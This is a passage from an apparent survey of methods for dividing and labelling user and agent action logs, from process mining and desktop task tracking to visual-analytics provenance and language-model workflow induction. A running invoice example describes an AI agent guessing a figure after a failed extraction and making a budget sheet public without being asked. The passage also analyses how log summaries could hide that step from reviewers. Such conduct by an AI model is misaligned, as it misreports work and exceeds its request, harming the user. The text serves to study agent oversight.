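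The invoice log contains a little repetition because the agent handled two invoices. If normalizing ignores whether a command succeeded and treats the two messages as the same element, and the two cells as the same element, the loop method finds an arrow from typing a figure back to opening a message. It extracts events 3–7 and 8–11 and discards the other five as noise, including event 12, which made the budget public. The mining stage then finds the same four-action routine that local process models would, with a support of 2/2, and treats the invented 950 as a normal entry.

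If the log covered only one invoice, the graph would be a straight line, so the program would find no loop, open no stretch and discard the entire log.

The other methods do little better. Trace alignment with a model of the user's request would delete event 12 in its first stage, before it could be reported as a deviation. Dividing after "Send" puts all 14 events of the run in one group. Rebmann and van der Aa's program would probably also find one chunk, since sending the message is the only event that clearly signals completion.

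A company could create repetition by pooling many runs of the same agent on similar requests. The common path would then stand out, and a permission change that happened once in a hundred runs would be easy to spot among the remaining actions, if the software kept them. But if the agent shared the sheet in every run, the software would list the permission change as an ordinary part of the routine.

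## Separating interleaved tasks in desktop and web histories

Software that looks for repeated routines finds few on an ordinary working day, when one person does many different things, most of them only once. *Real-Time Detection of Task Switches of Desktop Users* (Shen, Li and Dietterich, 2007) cites a field study of an investment firm whose workers handled about ten tasks a day, in episodes of about 12 minutes. *The Hidden Cost of Window Management* (Jeuris, Tell and colleagues, 2018) calls this sequential multitasking, in which people keep several long-lived tasks open and work on one at a time. They tend to switch when they finish part of a task, but colleagues and messages also interrupt them. *Activity Recognition in TaskTracer and CALO* (Dietterich, Keiser and colleagues, 2009), a set of slides on the desktop assistant TaskTracer, reports medians of 18.0 minutes between interruptions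 and 11.4 minutes to return after one.

After finding the points where a person switches tasks, we still have to decide which stretches belong to the same task, and this gets harder as the number of stretches grows. If all six boundaries between the seven application stretches in the invoice log were real task switches, there would still be 203 ways to assign the stretches to tasks.

Some programs, such as one that offers to save a person's place when an interruption begins, only need to detect switches between tasks. Measuring the time spent on each task or summarizing the day also requires assigning actions to tasks.

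### Inactivity timeouts

Website and search engine logs record each request and its time. Analysts traditionally start a new session whenever a user has been inactive for a fixed period, often 30 minutes. De Leoni and Dundar used this rule on the Dutch employment site, with a 15-minute limit.

In *Beyond the Session Timeout* (2008), Jones and Klinkner tested timeouts on searches from a major search engine that human editors had sorted into tasks. No timeout identified task boundaries with more than 70% precision. A short timeout splits a task when the user goes to lunch, while a long one merges a search for flights with a search for a plumber two minutes later. No timeout can separate interleaved tasks, which made up 17% of the total. Another 20% of tasks had a hierarchical structure.

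Jones and Klinkner instead trained classifiers to compare searches, using clues such as shared words, similar results and which searches people tend to make one after another. *Finding task boundaries in search logs* (2008), a blog post about the work, gives the example of "tribeca salon" after "new york hairdresser", which share no words. The classifiers were 92% accurate on fine-grained boundaries and 89–97% accurate in deciding whether two searches belonged to the same task when tasks were interleaved. The pairwise test still works when other searches come between the two, but accuracy on pairs can make a program look better than it is, as it does in the unadjusted Rand index.

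A reader of the blog post suggested a simpler solution, a button for starting a new session. TaskTracer's developers had already tried something similar on the desktop, and users often forgot to use it.

### Clicks without case identifiers

Process mining has its own version of the problem, because clicks in an app usually carry a user's identifier but no case identifier to show which clicks make up one use of the app. Pegoraro, Uysal and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Uncertain Case Identifiers in Interaction Logs*, recovered the cases for a German vehicle-sharing company. Besides the log, their program needs only a link graph, which is a map of the screens that lead directly to one another. It works in five stages:

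1. Count which screens follow which in each user's history, taking the last two screens into account.
2. Delete any transition that the link graph does not allow. If a history runs M, A, M, B, C and the app has no link from A to M, the user probably left and started again.
3. Generate artificial uses of the app by moving at random through the remaining transitions, in proportion to their frequency.
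4. Join these uses end to end with a marker between them, and train a small neural network to predict each item from its neighbors.
5. Run the network on the real log and place a boundary wherever the probability of a marker rises well above its value at the neighboring positions.

The log had about 990,000 events from 12,200 users. There was no reference grouping to compare against, so the researchers discussed the results with four experts from the company. The average case had 4.8 screens, compared with 6.7 when a five-minute timeout separated the cases. The experts guessed between 10 and 50. In the cases, many users reached their bookings through the menu, although the dashboard offered a direct route. One of the company's developers had noticed the same pattern in the raw data, which is good evidence that the cases reflected real user behavior.

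But some results may come from the method itself. The median case lasted 39.4 seconds on iPhones and 92.9 seconds on Android phones, and Pegoraro and colleagues acknowledge that the difference may arise because the two apps record screens differently. Their method also requires every case to occupy one unbroken stretch. If a user paused a booking to report damage to another car, it could at best split the booking in two.

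### Window titles and switches

A desktop offers more clues about a user's tasks than a web log. *SWISH* (Oliver, Surendran and Thakkar, 2006) detects tasks by grouping related windows. A related patent application, *Window Grouping*, describes using the words in window titles and the switches between windows as evidence.

Window titles and switching patterns can both be misleading evidence of which task a window belongs to. A title such as "Document1" or "Inbox" doesn't identify the task, and two unrelated projects may share a client's name. Switching back and forth between a spreadsheet and a web page suggests that they serve the same task, but someone who checks a chat window all day also switches between it and windows from unrelated tasks.

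*Hierarchical Task Instance Mining in Interaction Histories* (Schmidt, Kastl and colleagues, 2011) used all the text on display instead of just the titles. The program first combines all the work done on one file or page in one application, even if it was scattered through the day. It then clusters these units into tasks by the similarity of their words, giving more weight to text that stayed on the screen longer and to units that were close in time. Finally, it merges small clusters that the user often switched between.

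Eight researchers at a software company each did five tasks, with random interruptions. The best version had an F1 of 0.79 for assigning units to tasks. Individual users' scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.91, and the lowest was for someone who had consulted far more pages than the others. Schmidt and colleagues report that SWISH had scored 0.58 on four hours of one user's work when given the number of tasks in advance. The data differ too much to compare the scores directly, and all of the scores predate modern language models.

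The method misses some connections because it relies on shared words. Someone planning a trip might use a flight-booking site and a currency converter to work out a fare. A person would connect the two immediately, but their texts have little in common. The program also failed to assign pages that the user had opened and rejected during a search. Schmidt and colleagues see this as an advantage because those pages did not contribute to the result, but anyone checking an agent would want to know what it had read and discarded.

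The program also deletes any unit that lasts less than six seconds. An API call such as event 12, which made the budget sheet public, can finish in a fraction of a second.

### TaskTracer and TaskPredictor

TaskTracer, developed at Oregon State University, asks users to name their tasks and declare which one they are working on. It associates files, folders, messages and web pages with that task so it can bring them back when the user returns to it. Its weak point is its reliance on these declarations. *A hybrid learning system for recognizing user tasks from desktop activities* (Shen et al., 2006) introduced TaskPredictor, which learns from past declarations to predict the current task.

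The first version looked at one window at a time. It turned the window title and file path into a set of words, and a classifier estimated the probability of each task. If the most likely task differed from the one the user had declared and the confidence was high enough, a prompt offered to switch tasks. This version raised too many false alarms to be usable.

The 2007 version therefore considered a queue of recent windows together. The most successful method adds up a cost for each possible explanation of the queue:

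cost = Σ −ln P(task assigned to window i) + c × (number of switches)

The first term is large when the explanation assigns windows to unlikely tasks, and c is a fixed penalty for a switch. The program subtracts the lowest cost with one switch from the lowest cost with no switch and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold. The invented example below has two possible tasks, a budget and a trip, and uses c = 1.

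| Probability of "budget" in four windows | Lowest cost, no switch | Lowest cost, one switch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 | 1.93 | 3.74 | −1.81 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 | 3.43 | 1.66 | 1.77 |

With a threshold of 0, the method groups the odd window in the first row with the budget work and raises an alarm only for the second row. Comparing each window with the previous one would have raised two alarms in the first row, one when the user left the budget and one when they returned.

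Shen and colleagues tested this method on records of two to six months from four users, who had between 8 and 176 tasks. An alarm counted as correct if it came between one minute before and three minutes after a real switch. The method improved precision over the older method by more than 15%. It was the most precise of those tested when it caught less than 40% of the switches, but a rival method was more precise above that level. A queue of about ten windows worked best, because longer queues often contained more than one switch and the method allows for only one.

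Because the classifier chooses among named tasks, it can recognize a return to an earlier one. It therefore both detects switches and assigns windows to tasks, but only for tasks that the user has already defined and worked on. The queue is also designed to filter out brief detours. This is helpful when it prevents a pop-up every few minutes, but a brief detour may be the most important event in an agent's log.

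### Lumière: goals as probabilities

Microsoft's Lumière project, which began in 1993, tried to infer what a spreadsheet user was doing so that it could offer help. In *The Lumière Project* (1998), Horvitz, Breese and colleagues first tested how well people could do this. Experts in another room watched a user's screen and typed advice, which the user believed came from an experimental help system. The experts could identify users' goals, but they were typically unsure, and sometimes understood only after a period of confusion. When their advice was bad, users tried the suggested features, and the experts took this as a sign that they had guessed correctly.

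The software received atomic events from a special version of Excel, such as opening a menu or selecting a cell. To turn them into modeled events that meant something, the researchers wrote a small language of patterns:

- Rate(x, t): how many times event x occurs within t seconds or commands
- Seq(x₁, …, xₙ, t): these events occur in this order within t
- TightSeq(x₁, …, xₙ, t): the same, with no other events in between
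- Dwell(t): the user does nothing for at least t seconds

A designer could combine these to define a pause after scrolling, or "menu surfing". Saving with a toolbar button or a keyboard shortcut produced the same modeled event, "file saved".

A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables connected by conditional probabilities, then calculated how likely each of about 40 problems was. Evidence lost influence with age. Experts set a period during which an observation kept its full force and a rate at which it then faded. With exponential fading, the probability of an observation given a goal would be:

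p(n) = p_absent + (p_now − p_absent) × 0.5^(n/h)

Here n is the number of actions since fading began, h is the half-life, p_now is the probability for a fresh observation, and p_absent is the probability with no observation. If p_now is 0.6, p_absent is 0.2 and h is five actions, the probability falls to 0.4 after five actions and 0.3 after ten.

Fading old evidence suits a program that only needs the user's current goal, but it makes interleaved tasks harder to separate, because the evidence about an earlier task has also faded by the time the user returns from a long interruption. Lumière also never assigned past events to tasks. Its lasting contribution is its list of possible goals with probabilities, which a log viewer could show instead of a single label. For event 12, the viewer might list "give Dana access" as the most likely purpose, alongside others.

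Very little of this reached the public. The Office Assistant in Office 97 covered many more goals, but it considered only a few recent actions, ignored combinations of events over time, and displayed its inferences only when the user asked for help.

### FOCAL: a separate memory for each task

Language models can describe a screenshot in words, so a program no longer has to rely on titles and word counts. But a model that describes a whole day in one pass may mix details from different tasks. Yin, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *FOCAL*, published in April, address this by sorting actions into tasks before describing them. The system has five components, which the researchers call agents:

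- The Filter Agent discards invalid observations and records the application, window title and screenshot for each remaining action.
- The Brain Agent reads the list of applications and titles for the whole session, without the screenshots. It assigns each action to a task and decides which screenshots are worth examining.
- The Record Agent describes those screenshots, using only earlier descriptions from the same task as context.
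- The Memory Agent keeps a separate store of descriptions for each task.
- The Summary Agent writes a summary of each task at the end.

The system runs entirely on the user's own computer, in this case a laptop with 16 GB of memory, and uses a small language model. It examined an average of 4.8 screenshots per session, with sessions averaging 17.3 actions, and used 60.4% fewer tokens (the units of text and image data that a model processes) than a baseline that examined every screenshot.

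The test data consist of 420 sessions built from 2,572 screenshots of software tutorials. In 320 sessions, the researchers combined two to four tasks, such as generating an image, editing it and putting it on a slide. In the other 100, a short visit to YouTube interrupts a long creative task, which then resumes.

Task-count accuracy is the share of sessions in which the system found the right number of tasks. Key information recall measures how many important facts reached the summary of the right task:

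recall = c / (c + 2w + m)

Here c is the number of facts in the right summary, w the number in the wrong one and m the number missing. If a session has ten facts, with six in the right summary, two in the wrong one and two missing, the score is 6/12 = 0.50.

| System | Task count, mixed sessions | Recall, mixed sessions | Task count, interrupted sessions | Recall, interrupted sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
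| Baseline: describes every screenshot without memory | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| FOCAL with one shared memory | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| FOCAL | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

The strongest evidence for separate memories comes from the interrupted sessions. The baseline almost never found the right number of tasks, probably because it counted the resumed task as a new one. FOCAL with a shared memory counted tasks nearly as well as the full version but recalled far less, so the separate memories account for most of the gain in recall.

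FOCAL's results are weaker for mixed sessions, where it counted tasks slightly less accurately than the baseline. In another test, a version that examined every screenshot and kept one shared memory scored higher than FOCAL on both recall (0.66) and task-count accuracy (0.79), although a model rated FOCAL's summaries higher for overall quality. Separate memories therefore look most useful when the system can't examine every screenshot.

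Yin and colleagues illustrate FOCAL with a session in which someone downloads an image, edits it in Photoshop and prepares slides in PowerPoint, returning to an earlier objective along the way. The baseline broke the session into many short segments. FOCAL recovered the three tasks and treated the return as a continuation of the earlier task, despite the change of window.

This test is easier than real work because its tasks mostly use different applications, which the Brain Agent can see in its list. In contrast, nearly all the pairs of tasks that Jiang and colleagues spliced together shared an application. The loop method's results on streams also showed that a method can find the right number of tasks but get their contents wrong.

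### The two mail visits

The invoice log has the same difficulty on a small scale. Events 1–4 and events 8–9 are both visits to the mail program, with the same window and almost the same actions. A method that groups windows by title would combine them. That would be correct at the level of the whole request, since both visits serve the budget, but they are different steps. The first visit finds the invoices and gets the file for the first total, and the second gets the file for the other total.

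The difference is what happened to the files. The agent extracted text from the first file in event 5 and typed 1200 in event 7, then tried to extract text from the second file in event 10. A program that traces each file from download to use can therefore connect event 8 with event 10 rather than with event 3. The trace stops at event 10 because the extraction failed and produced nothing for event 11 to use. Only its position in the sheet links the agent's guess to the second invoice, and a good grouping would show that the guess did not come from the file.

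Tracing files also works when steps are interleaved, as they would be if the agent had downloaded both files before extracting text from either. No set of boundaries could then separate the two steps into unbroken groups. *Taking Search to Task* (Shah, White and colleagues, 2023) describes a task as a tree whose branches are smaller tasks and whose lowest level consists of observable actions. In this tree, the two mail visits would be on different branches below the same request. Jiang and colleagues' program does something similar for whole tasks, collecting related activities from anywhere in the log into profiles.

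### Agents that run several jobs at once

A person at a desktop usually has one window in focus, but an agent can run a long command in the background, hand work to sub-agents and answer another request at the same time. Its log may contain events from three jobs within the same second. Pauses are then weak evidence of a switch between tasks, and API calls have no window titles to compare.

Interleaving is also a problem in supercomputer logs, which Zakay and Feitelson describe in *On Identifying User Session Boundaries in Parallel Workload Logs* as many users' job streams mixed together. Analysts traditionally started a new session when more than about 20 minutes passed between the end of one job and the submission of the next, but Zakay and Feitelson show that this rule is unreliable for parallel work.

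Agent logs can be easier to separate than human ones because an agent's software can attach an identifier to every call. If each sub-agent handles one job and the log records which sub-agent made each call, grouping the calls by sub-agent separates the jobs. The identifiers help less when a single agent works on two requests in the same conversation, or when one call serves both.

A wrong assignment can also make an unrequested action look legitimate. Suppose the user had also asked the agent to publish a price list for customers, and the agent worked on both requests at once. Publishing the price list requires opening a sheet to anyone with the link, so a program that assigned events by type would probably put event 12 under that request. The user would see a permission change under a request that called for one, and could notice the mistake only if the log named the budget as the sheet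 the agent had opened.

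## Inferring an analyst's intent from interactions with charts

Assigning events to the right task doesn't explain the choices someone made within it. Suppose two fraud investigators flag the same bank transfer, one after searching for a combination of country and product known to be risky, and the other after following up a sudden spike on a timeline. A log that only linked their clicks to the task "look for fraud" wouldn't show this difference.

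Researchers in visual analytics, the study of how people reason with interactive charts, try to recover such differences from interaction provenance, a record of how someone explored data through charts. *Analytic Provenance* treats this as its own field because how an analyst reached a conclusion can matter as much as the conclusion. For example, a client can't check an investment recommendation if the analyst kept only the final charts, and the analyst may not remember the reasoning behind it. In *Helping Users Recall Their Reasoning Process*, Lipford, Stukes and colleagues found that analysts remembered little of how they had reached their discoveries.

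Charts suit this work because grounding is easy. A charting tool can identify which data a click selected, so it can record "highlighted Mexico" instead of a pair of coordinates. Inferring why the analyst highlighted Mexico is still difficult.

### The tiers of Gotz and Zhou

Gotz and Zhou (2009), in *Characterizing users' visual analytic activity for insight provenance*, gave 30 people an hour either to find investments on a map of the stock market or to plan a business event across several cities. The two groups used different tools for different purposes, but at a certain level of detail they did the same things, such as zooming in and writing notes. Gotz and Zhou distinguish four tiers of activity and illustrate them with a stock analyst called Bob.

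| Tier | Bob's example |
|---|---|
| Task | Find market insights to support investment recommendations |
| Sub-task | Identify the best and worst financial companies of the last eight weeks |
| Action | Sort the companies by change in price |
| Event | Drag to select the companies, right-click, choose "Sort", set the options, submit |

A sub-task corresponds to a step. An action is smaller, and Gotz and Zhou describe it by its type, its intent and its parameters. They found about 20 types in the tools they surveyed, including filter, sort, zoom, bookmark and undo. They sized actions as units that a user might want to undo, such as a filter rather than a single click.

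Software can detect actions automatically because it has to carry them out. Google Maps offered three ways to zoom in (a double click, a slider and a "plus" button), and the program can record them all as "zoom" because they call for the same response. Gotz and Zhou built HARVEST, a charting system in which every chart reports the user's actions in these terms. One developer could reduce a chart's many kinds of controls, from dragging to pop-up menus, to four actions.

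However, "intent" has a narrow meaning here. Every action has one or more of four intents: to change the data, the view, the notes or the history of actions. Sorting is always labeled as an intent to change the view, so the label doesn't show whether Bob wanted to find the best companies, find the worst ones or quickly check the data for errors.

That purpose belongs to the upper tiers, which are much harder to detect. Sub-tasks depend on the field, so a travel planner would never have Bob's, and no short list could cover everyone's. Analysts may also divide a task several times before reaching anything concrete. In *A Grammar-Based Approach for Applying Visualization Taxonomies to Interaction Logs*, Gathani, Monadjemi and colleagues (2022) observe that researchers have proposed many classifications of analysts' tasks but no formal method for applying them to logs. They propose using a grammar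 to do this.

Gotz and Zhou's participants explored for a while and then recorded what they had found, so their system ends a sub-task when the user writes a note or saves a bookmark. They call the resulting sequence of actions a trail. If an analyst queries for stocks, splits them by sector, sorts them by price-to-earnings ratio and bookmarks the chart, those four actions form one trail. A trail can branch when the user returns to an earlier view, or contain an older trail when the user reopens a bookmark.

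In one example, a HARVEST bookmark shows that more news articles about England mentioned the bank Northern Rock than any other bank. The trail also shows that the user got there by looking into a spike in articles about England in September 2007. Users liked the trails, and one said the actions "match well with what I consider [my] individual steps". This feedback on the actions is encouraging, but Gotz and Zhou did not measure how often a trail matched a real sub-task.

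The invoice log gives some reason to doubt the rule, which treats everything before a note as work that led to the note. If typing a figure and sending a message both count as recording a result, the rule produces three trails: events 1–7, 8–11 and 12–14. This is the three-step grouping that hides the sharing change inside "tell Dana".

### Reading fraud analysts' logs

Dou, Jeong and colleagues, in *Recovering Reasoning Process From User Interactions*, tested how much of an analyst's reasoning other people could recover from a log. Ten financial analysts, with an average of 9.9 years of experience, each spent 20 minutes looking for suspicious transfers with WireVis, a tool developed with analysts at Bank of America. The artificial data contained 300 transactions with 29 keywords, such as countries and goods, and nine planted suspicious cases. The analysts thought aloud as they worked and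 wrote down suspicious transactions on paper.

The researchers used the video and spoken comments to write a reference account of each session, with three kinds of entry. A finding was a decision the analyst made after a discovery. A strategy was the approach that led to the finding, such as looking for transfers that involve both Mexico and pharmaceuticals. A method was the series of actions the analyst took to carry out the strategy, such as highlighting the two keywords and opening the matching accounts.

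Four students who knew WireVis but had no training in fraud detection then tried to reconstruct the reasoning. They saw only the logs, in one viewer that showed activity over time and another that showed which transactions the analyst had covered. On average, they spent 13 minutes investigating each log and 11 minutes writing annotations.

| | Strategies | Methods | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly recovered | 60% | 60% | 79% |
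| After counting false detections | 55% | 58% | 76% |
| With half credit for partly wrong answers | 71% | 73% | 82% |

The figures for strategies and methods are impressive because the grading was strict. A student who named four of the five keywords in a strategy got no credit in the first row. But findings were graded leniently, because students only had to notice that the analyst had made a decision, not say whether the analyst thought the transaction was suspicious.

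Analysts stopped clicking while they wrote on the sheet, so the students also looked for gaps in the timeline, marked a finding at each one and worked backward to the strategy. Dou and colleagues argue that this shortcut would work outside the laboratory because analysts normally write down what they discover. But the 79% partly reflects how easy pauses are to spot. Agents may pause before every event, so the shortcut would transfer poorly to their logs.

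The students did much worse at inferring the methods of two analysts who had been following spikes in a time chart. The logs recorded what these analysts selected but not the shape they had noticed. Dou and colleagues suggest linking the log viewer to the screen recording so that readers can look up the ambiguous parts.

The students recovered findings and methods more accurately as they read more logs. Dou and colleagues attribute this to practice, but all four students read the logs in the same order, so their accuracy may have risen because the later logs were easier.

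### Automatic grouping

Tools for revisiting past charts can shorten a history by grouping actions, without inferring what the user was thinking. In *Graphical Histories for Visualization*, Heer, Mackinlay and colleagues redesigned the history feature of Tableau, a commercial charting program. Each entry stores the state of the chart and the action that produced it. If the user returns to an old state and does something new, the history branches. An entry can also contain smaller entries, which designers of such tools typically group with chunking rules based on the type and timing of actions. For example, a rule could combine several color changes made in quick succession. Heer and colleagues estimate that their techniques reduce the number of displayed states by more than 60%.

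Mohseni, Pena and Ragan (2018), in *ProvThreads*, try to get closer to the analyst's thinking by using the subject of the data. They recorded 24 sessions in which people investigated fictional intelligence scenarios by reading, searching and annotating documents. Their program works as follows:

1. A topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, assigns each document its most probable topic.
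2. Each interaction takes the topic of its document, so opening a document about topic A and writing a note about topic A both count as A.
3. The program combines topics that the analyst used at around the same time.
4. A new segment starts when the analyst switches to a different group of topics.

The researchers chose this criterion after reviewing the videos and spoken comments to see when participants changed goals. Long segments suggest a focused inspection, and bursts of short ones may mean the analyst is connecting several topics. The researchers demonstrate the display but report no score against a reference grouping. A topic can also stay the same while the goal changes, as when an analyst rereads the same documents to test a new suspicion.

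*Tessera* (Yan, Gu and Rzeszotarski, 2021) uses both the user's interactions and the data on display, so that one can compensate when the other is uninformative. For instance, a small change to a setting may bring entirely different data into view. The program also looks for returns to earlier states, which may mean that the analyst is testing a hypothesis. It recognized when analysts moved from one goal to the next better than a hierarchical method and a graph-based method did. Part of the evidence came from people who described their goals aloud. Yan and colleagues still warn that there are "few guarantees" that logged events correspond to what users think.

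Another approach is to predict the next interaction. Wan, Garnett and Ottley (2018), in *Learning and Anticipating Future Actions During Exploratory Data Analysis*, use a hidden Markov model, which treats the user's attention as an unseen state that changes gradually and produces the clicks. For position on a chart, the change is

z(t+1) = z(t) + ε

where z is the point of attention and ε is a small random movement. For a category such as color, attention stays the same with probability ρ and otherwise moves to one of the other colors, each equally likely. The model also estimates how much the user cares about each feature.

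On a map of reported crimes, 95% to 97% of users' clicks fell within the set of points the model predicted, and accuracy was typically high after three clicks. The score depends on the size of the set, since a larger set is more likely to contain a click. More importantly, the model uses visual features and has no information about the user's task. It could predict that someone will keep clicking on thefts near a station without distinguishing a resident worried about safety from a police officer planning patrols.

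Wan and colleagues suggest a version for sequences of tasks, in which attention either drifts as before or jumps to a new place because a task has ended. The probability of a jump could then be used as evidence of a boundary between tasks.

### How people divide an analysis

In *Empirical Insights into Analytic Provenance Summarization*, Esmaeili, Suarez and colleagues (2024) asked 25 students from fields including computer science, mathematics and linguistics to do the segmenting. Each student received a recording, about 90 minutes long, of someone else investigating one of three fictional intelligence scenarios. There were six recordings, two for each scenario. Students could see the screen video, the logged interactions and a transcript of the analyst's spoken comments, and clicking on a line of the transcript moved the video to that point.

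The students divided the whole recording into stages, choosing their number and length, and summarized each stage on an index card with its start and end times. The researchers excluded seven students whose cards had missing or inaccurate times, did not cover the whole recording, or showed that they had misunderstood the task. This left 18 students.

These 18 students wrote 157 cards. (The paper also gives the total as 175, but 157 fits its average of 8.7 cards per person.) The most common number of stages was seven, and the range was 3 to 19. Excluding six outliers, a stage lasted 8.08 minutes on average, but 41% lasted less than three minutes. Most of the short stages came at the beginning, when the analyst was getting familiar with the documents, or at the end, when the analyst was drawing conclusions. A program that divided a session into equal parts would therefore match the students'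 stages poorly. However, some of the long middle stages may reflect students skimming the recording, because the whole study session lasted only about as long as the recording.

Two researchers examined the cards, the timestamps and the students' interview answers to find out why boundaries fell where they did, and sorted the reasons into eleven themes.

| Reason for starting a new stage | Share |
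|---|---|
| The analyst made an important finding in the data | 23% |
| The analyst began a different kind of action, such as organizing documents | 20% |
| The analyst began to explore with a specific purpose | 17% |
| The analyst reached a deeper insight or began to draw conclusions | 13% |
| Attention moved to a different document or item | 11% |
| Attention moved to a different topic | 5% |
| The analyst went back over earlier information | 4% |
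| Four others, including dead ends and completed actions | 6% |

Esmaeili and colleagues consider most of these reasons detectable by computer, which seems optimistic for the most common one. A log records that an analyst opened a document, but not that the document contained the clue that changed the investigation. Changes of item or topic are easier to detect, but they account for only 16% of the reasons. Changes of topic, the signal that ProvThreads uses, account for 5%. The students also had a transcript of the analyst's thoughts, which an ordinary log lacks.

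Dead ends accounted for less than 2%, which may suit a summary that communicates an investigation but not one used to check an agent.

A typical card had about 20 words. Half of the significant terms referred to the data, either directly ("Kenya") or indirectly ("this doc"). Actions such as searching made up 17%, strategies 12%, findings and insights 6% each, and stated reasons less than 3%. Over the course of a summary, terms for actions became less common and those for findings and insights more common, so a program that filled in the same template for every stage would not match what people wrote.

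About two-thirds of these terms describe data or actions, which software could record. This is a good sign for automatic summaries, although the share may be high partly because people find data and actions easier to report than reasons. The study did not test which summaries helped readers most, and with about three students per recording, it is too small to establish whether people agree on where the boundaries belong. Esmaeili and colleagues conclude that no single summary is correct for everyone, and recommend letting users adjust the level of detail.

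### The same clicks, different reasons

All of these methods face the objection that one sequence of clicks can fit several lines of thought. In an example from Visualization Design Lab's *Reusing workflows* (2023), an analyst selects some points on a scatterplot and filters them out. The analyst could mean "these particular points" or "the outliers". Both readings fit the original chart, but they can select different points when the data change. After the researchers added three new outliers, replaying the saved selection missed two of them. They therefore record the pattern behind a selection as well as the points, which works only if the program identifies the right pattern.

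Later clicks sometimes reveal the intent behind earlier ones. In a simulation by Wan and colleagues, a user clicks on several blue dots near the middle of a chart, and the model predicts more clicks on blue dots in that area. When the user then clicks on a green dot in the same place, the model infers that position matters more than color. But the log may not record such clues, as the example of the spike-watching analysts shows. The tool's design also matters. *Capturing Reasoning Process through User Interaction* (Dou, Ribarsky and Chang, 2010) compares visualization systems by criteria for determining what an interaction meant.

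Evidence partly supports the common view that notes and think-aloud records narrow the choice. If the analyst who filtered out the points had written "removed outliers", the first reading would be much less likely. Pauses for note-taking helped the students in Dou and colleagues' study locate findings, even without the notes. In *Characterizing the Quality of Insight by Interactions* (He, Micallef and colleagues, 2020), 14 people exploring data on cancer drugs typed in their tasks and insights, so the researchers could connect these with their clicks. Drilling down into details tended to go with insights that were more valuable to the field, and exploring new items with more unexpected ones.

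Gotz and Zhou point out that people's notes usually include only the final chart and leave out the intermediate ones, even those that prompted new questions. Thinking aloud captures more, but few people would do it all day at work. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that their reference accounts are interpretations and may not perfectly reflect what the analysts were thinking, so the 60% for strategies measures only agreement with those accounts. Notes and spoken comments probably help least during open-ended exploration, when analysts may not have a clear purpose to report.

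*Utilizing Provenance as an Attribute for Visual Data Analysis* (Narechania, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents ProvenanceLens, a tool that shows analysts which data they have used and how recently, without guessing why. It scores how often an analyst has used an item by dividing the number of interactions with that item by the number with the most-used item. If an analyst looked at one film four times and another once, the films would score 1.0 and 0.25, and the analyst could sort or color the chart by these scores.

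Sixteen people used the tool for a decision-making task and gave accurate, confident answers to questions about their own analysis and someone else's. Some were surprised that their record differed from their memory, which led them to reflect on what they had done. Because the scores don't include the purpose of a click, they can't mislabel it. An analyst can supply the purpose from memory, but a user reading similar scores for an agent's work would have to infer it.

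## Language models that divide and label action logs

Most of the methods so far need something besides the log, such as many repetitions of the same work, an analyst's description of it or a list of tasks that the user has named. A language model can read "Download" on a button or recognize a budget in a screenshot without having seen the user's earlier work, so it can propose and label steps for work that happened only once.

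Researchers usually divide the work into stages rather than giving the model a whole log and asking for steps. They clean the log, ground each event, place boundaries, merge pieces that belong together, label the pieces and arrange the labels in a hierarchy.

### The pipeline on the invoice log

Wang and colleagues built a pipeline of this kind, which they call workflow induction, to compare people with agents. Their recorder stored every key press and scroll as a separate event. The cleaning stage merged consecutive key presses and consecutive scrolls, and turned two clicks within 0.1 seconds into a double click. Cleaning reduced the average human session from 5,831.1 events to 981.1.

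For grounding, Jiang and colleagues give the recorded input and the screenshots from before and after it to a model that accepts images. The model describes what the input did, in which application and to which object. In one of their examples, a click at coordinates (1900.8, 29.5) becomes "bring the Codex app to the foreground". They tell the model to describe only the local operation, not to invent motives, and to write "not sure" if the screenshots don't make a detail clear. For event 11, the model should report that the agent typed 950 into a cell. For event 12, the permission change, the two screenshots may be identical, which would leave the model with nothing to report.

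Jiang and colleagues skip grounding for coding agents because a tool call already specifies an operation. They treat each call and its result as one activity, which would keep event 12 as a separate unit. But matching calls to results takes some guesswork. If an agent issues three calls at once and only two results come back, the converter treats the first call as having no output and pairs the other two with the results in order. If the last call was the one without output, the error message from a failed extraction would be matched to the wrong command.

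Wang and colleagues find possible boundaries by comparing consecutive screenshots. They use the mean squared error:

MSE = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

Here n is the number of pixels, and pᵢ and qᵢ are the values of the same pixel in the two screenshots. Suppose the values run from 0 to 1 and the screen has two million pixels. Switching from the mail program to the sheet might change 80% of the pixels by 0.5, for an error of 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20. Typing 950 might change 200 pixels by 1, for an error of 0.0001. The permission change could have an error of 0. A large error suggests a boundary, but zooming in on a page also changes most pixels, so this stage produces too many pieces.

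Screen similarity can divide a log even if the actor had no goal. For *ScaleCUA*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2025) collected training data for agents by having programs explore applications with random actions. They split the recordings by screen similarity into more than 15,000 short sequences. A model can learn from these how screens typically follow one another, but any label giving a sequence a purpose would be made up.

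In the merging stage, Wang and colleagues use Claude Sonnet 3.7 to join neighboring pieces that have the same state, tools and goal. For example, widening a column, making a header bold and adding borders become a single formatting step. However, in their published prompt, they ask the model only whether two screens show the same software. Applied literally to the invoice log, this prompt would produce the seven steps by application, with the guess and the permission change together in events 11–12. If an agent did everything in one terminal window, the whole log would become one step.

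The model then writes a goal for each piece and summarizes neighboring goals into broader ones, until one goal covers the whole session. Wang and colleagues found that the broader goals were more accurate when the model wrote them from the narrower ones. For events 11–12, the label might be "fill in the second total", under a broader goal such as "enter the invoice totals". The hierarchy goes down to single events, so a user could still find the permission change, but neither label would lead them to look for it.

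### Wang and colleagues' quality checks

Wang and colleagues scored the finished steps on action-goal consistency and modularity. Action-goal consistency is the share of steps whose events fit the stated goal. Modularity is the share of steps that cover a single topic and don't repeat a neighboring step.

| | Human sessions | Agent sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Action-goal consistency | 92.8% | 95.6% |
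| Modularity | 83.8% | 98.1% |

Agents' steps may be more modular because their logs are much shorter and contain fewer detours. A language model judged the steps' consistency and modularity, and its judgments agreed reasonably well with manual ones, with kappas of 0.637 for consistency and 0.781 for modularity.

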